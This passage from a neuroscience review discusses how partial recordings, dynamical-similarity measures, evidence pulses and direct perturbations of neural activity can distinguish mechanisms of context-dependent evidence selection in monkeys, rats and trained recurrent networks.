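This weakens the case for a line attractor in the monkeys, since the slowest modes in the fitted models could partly reflect unrecorded neurons. But when the simulated circuit had symmetric connections, Qian and colleagues' fits correctly showed whether it had a line attractor. Valente and colleagues fitted rank-one networks to samples of units from a network trained on the context-dependent task, and could reproduce its activity from as few as 1% of the units. However, their test measured how well the activity matched, and the match was also excellent for the chain.

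Recording only some of a circuit's neurons can also hide how it selects evidence. In the three-unit network described earlier, switching off the relay unit is pure selection vector modulation in terms of firing rates. But if we record only the unit that holds the total, we see the same dynamics in both contexts and evidence arriving in only one, so we would call the mechanism direct input modulation.

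Recording more neurons also reduces the error that comes from sampling only part of the circuit. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) considers an ideal case in which the researcher knows the equations and the recorded neurons' weights, and only has to reconstruct the circuit's hidden variable from a sample of neurons. Even then, the reconstruction can be far off when the sample is very sparse. For example, suppose the hidden variable is the average of one number per neuron, and these numbers have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5. The typical error of the estimate is 0.7 with a random sample of 50 neurons and 0.07 with 5,000.

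Anatomical data can help when recorded activity fits more than one mechanism. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) uses a simulated zebrafish in which one population of neurons depends on input from another. A model fitted without anatomical information largely missed this input and relied on recurrent dynamics that were absent from the simulation. A second model was given a map of which connections between the two populations were possible, but not their strengths. It recovered the signs and relative sizes of the connections, and it relaxed after a disturbance much as the simulated fish did. A comparable map of the pathways into a monkey's prefrontal cortex might help determine whether context changes the inputs or the dynamics.

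### Measures of dynamical similarity

A different approach is to compare two systems directly, without first naming a mechanism. Measures of shape ask how well a rotation can match one set of trajectories to another, as Tolmachev and Engel did with their trained networks. Measures of dynamical similarity compare the rules by which activity changes. A typical one fits a linear system to each set of activity, with matrices $A_1$ and $A_2$, and calculates

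$$d = \min_C \lVert A_1 - C A_2 C^T\rVert,$$

where $C$ can be any rotation or reflection. The matching is necessary because neuron 5 in a network has no counterpart in a monkey.

For this task, the freedom to rotate and reflect is a problem. In the two-dimensional example of selection vector modulation, the recurrent dynamics (with $L = 1$) are

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & k\\ 0 & -1\end{pmatrix},$$

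with $k = 0.5$ in the motion context and $k = -0.5$ in the colour context. Reflecting the second axis turns one matrix into the other, so $d$ is zero, although the same motion pulse moves the total by 1 in one context and by 0 in the other. The measure ignores the direction of the input, and selection depends on how the input lines up with the dynamics.

The same measure would also give a distance of zero between this network and one that uses indirect input modulation, in which $k$ is 0.5 in both contexts. To separate them, the measure has to use a single $C$ for both contexts, because no single reflection can map two different matrices to the same matrix. Including the input vectors in the comparison is better still, because $C$ then has to match those too.

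Even an improved measure can't distinguish systems with identical activity, like the pair of networks that Zhang and colleagues constructed. Such measures are more useful for sorting many networks into groups than for identifying the mechanism in a brain.

### What a pulse can separate

The pulse test of Pagan and colleagues uses the known time at which the evidence arrives, information the averages lack. It separates fast from slow selection but can't tell whether slow selection comes from changed dynamics or from an indirectly changed input.

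Selection vector modulation can also look like direct input modulation if the recurrent dynamics are very fast. Under pure selection vector modulation, the difference between contexts after a pulse grows as $1 - e^{-t/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the relaxation time. Its average over the first 20 milliseconds, the time resolution of the rat data, is 9% of the final value if $\tau$ is 100 milliseconds and 57% if $\tau$ is 10 milliseconds.

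There is no exact equivalent for the monkeys' dots, but an experimenter could briefly set the coherence of one signal to zero. When Soldado-Magraner and colleagues simulated this with their fitted models, the interruption had the largest effect in the models with changed inputs, because those had the strongest inputs. The differences were small enough that an experiment might miss them.

### Pushing the neurons themselves

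A push on the neurons bypasses the sensory input, so it can test the recurrent dynamics separately. Take the three pure mechanisms from the earlier example in the plane, whose choice axis is $(1,0)$, and add a push of $(0,1)$ to the activity in both contexts. The table gives the difference between the relevant and the irrelevant context in the movement along the choice axis:

| Mechanism | Right after a pulse of evidence | Once the activity has settled | Once it has settled after a push of (0, 1) |
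| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selection vector modulation | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Indirect input modulation | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Direct input modulation | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The pulse and the push together distinguish all three mechanisms, because the final movement after a push $\mathbf p$ is $\mathbf s\cdot\mathbf p$, so we can measure the selection vector $\mathbf s$ by pushing in enough directions.

This experiment would take many trials. If the relevant activity has 16 dimensions, the experimenter must push it in 16 directions in each context. If the final position varies from trial to trial by twice the length of the push, estimating each entry of the selection vector to within 0.1 takes 400 trials per direction, or 12,800 in all, in addition to trials without a push. The monkeys in the 2013 study averaged about 2,000 trials per session, so the experiment would take more than six sessions, and the electrodes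 would probably not pick up the same neurons throughout.

Soldado-Magraner and colleagues simulated an experiment that would be easier to run. At the start of the analysed period, they pushed the activity of their fitted models along the 20 directions in which the recorded activity varied most, which an experimenter can find without fitting a model. In the models with changed dynamics, the effects of pushes in several directions grew before they faded. In the models with fixed dynamics, the effects only decayed, and models in which both the inputs and the dynamics could change were in between. These results were consistent across the 100 models of each class. The differences were clear in the size of the total response but much less so along the choice axis, so an experimenter who measured only the choice signal could miss them.

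The growth of a push doesn't prove that the dynamics change with context. Suppose that the selection vector is $(1,3)$ in both contexts and the input changes from $(\tfrac12, \tfrac16)$ to $(\tfrac12, -\tfrac16)$. The pulses then end at 1 and 0 along the choice axis, purely through indirect input modulation. A push of $(0,1)$ still ends three units along that axis in both contexts. Comparing the same push across contexts is more reliable, because the result is the same whenever the dynamics are the same.

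Models fitted to activity are a poor guide to which perturbations to try. Jiayi Zhang and a co-author trained a 200-unit network on a delayed decision task, then trained other 200-unit networks to copy it unit by unit (*Enhancing the causal predictive power in recurrent network models of neural dynamics*, 2025). The copies reproduced the original's activity and choices almost perfectly, but under the same perturbation their activity diverged drastically from the original's because their connections differed. By fitting latent circuits, the researchers found a simpler low-rank structure that the networks shared. Perturbations aligned with this structure had nearly the same effect in all of them.

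Pushes along the shared structure have predictable effects, but a push can't help to choose between the candidate models if they all predict the same effect. The best pushes are those whose predicted effects differ between mechanisms but not between models that share a mechanism. The 20 directions in the monkey data are promising for this reason.

*Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a model fitted to recordings with stimulation recovers the hidden state up to an affine transformation, so the estimate may be a rotated, stretched or shifted version of the true state. In the paper's study of recordings from electrodes inside the human skull, the analysis excludes the channels at the sites stimulated on each trial because the stimulation saturates them. When channels are missing, one of the conditions for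 recovery is that every pattern of missing channels also occurs in data without active stimulation.

An affine ambiguity would do no harm to the main question. If the estimated state is $M\mathbf x + \mathbf b$, the input vector becomes $M\mathbf i$ and the selection vector becomes $(M^T)^{-1}\mathbf s$, and

$$\left((M^T)^{-1}\mathbf s\right)\cdot\left(M\,\mathbf i\right) = \mathbf s\cdot\mathbf i.$$

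If $M$ is the same in both contexts, the shares of selection vector modulation and input modulation stay the same. Moving from activations to firing rates changes these shares, because the units' slopes differ between contexts. The split between direct and indirect input modulation changes more easily, because stretching the space changes which directions are perpendicular to the choice axis. To measure this split, a researcher would first have to convert the estimated vectors back into the firing rates of the recorded neurons.
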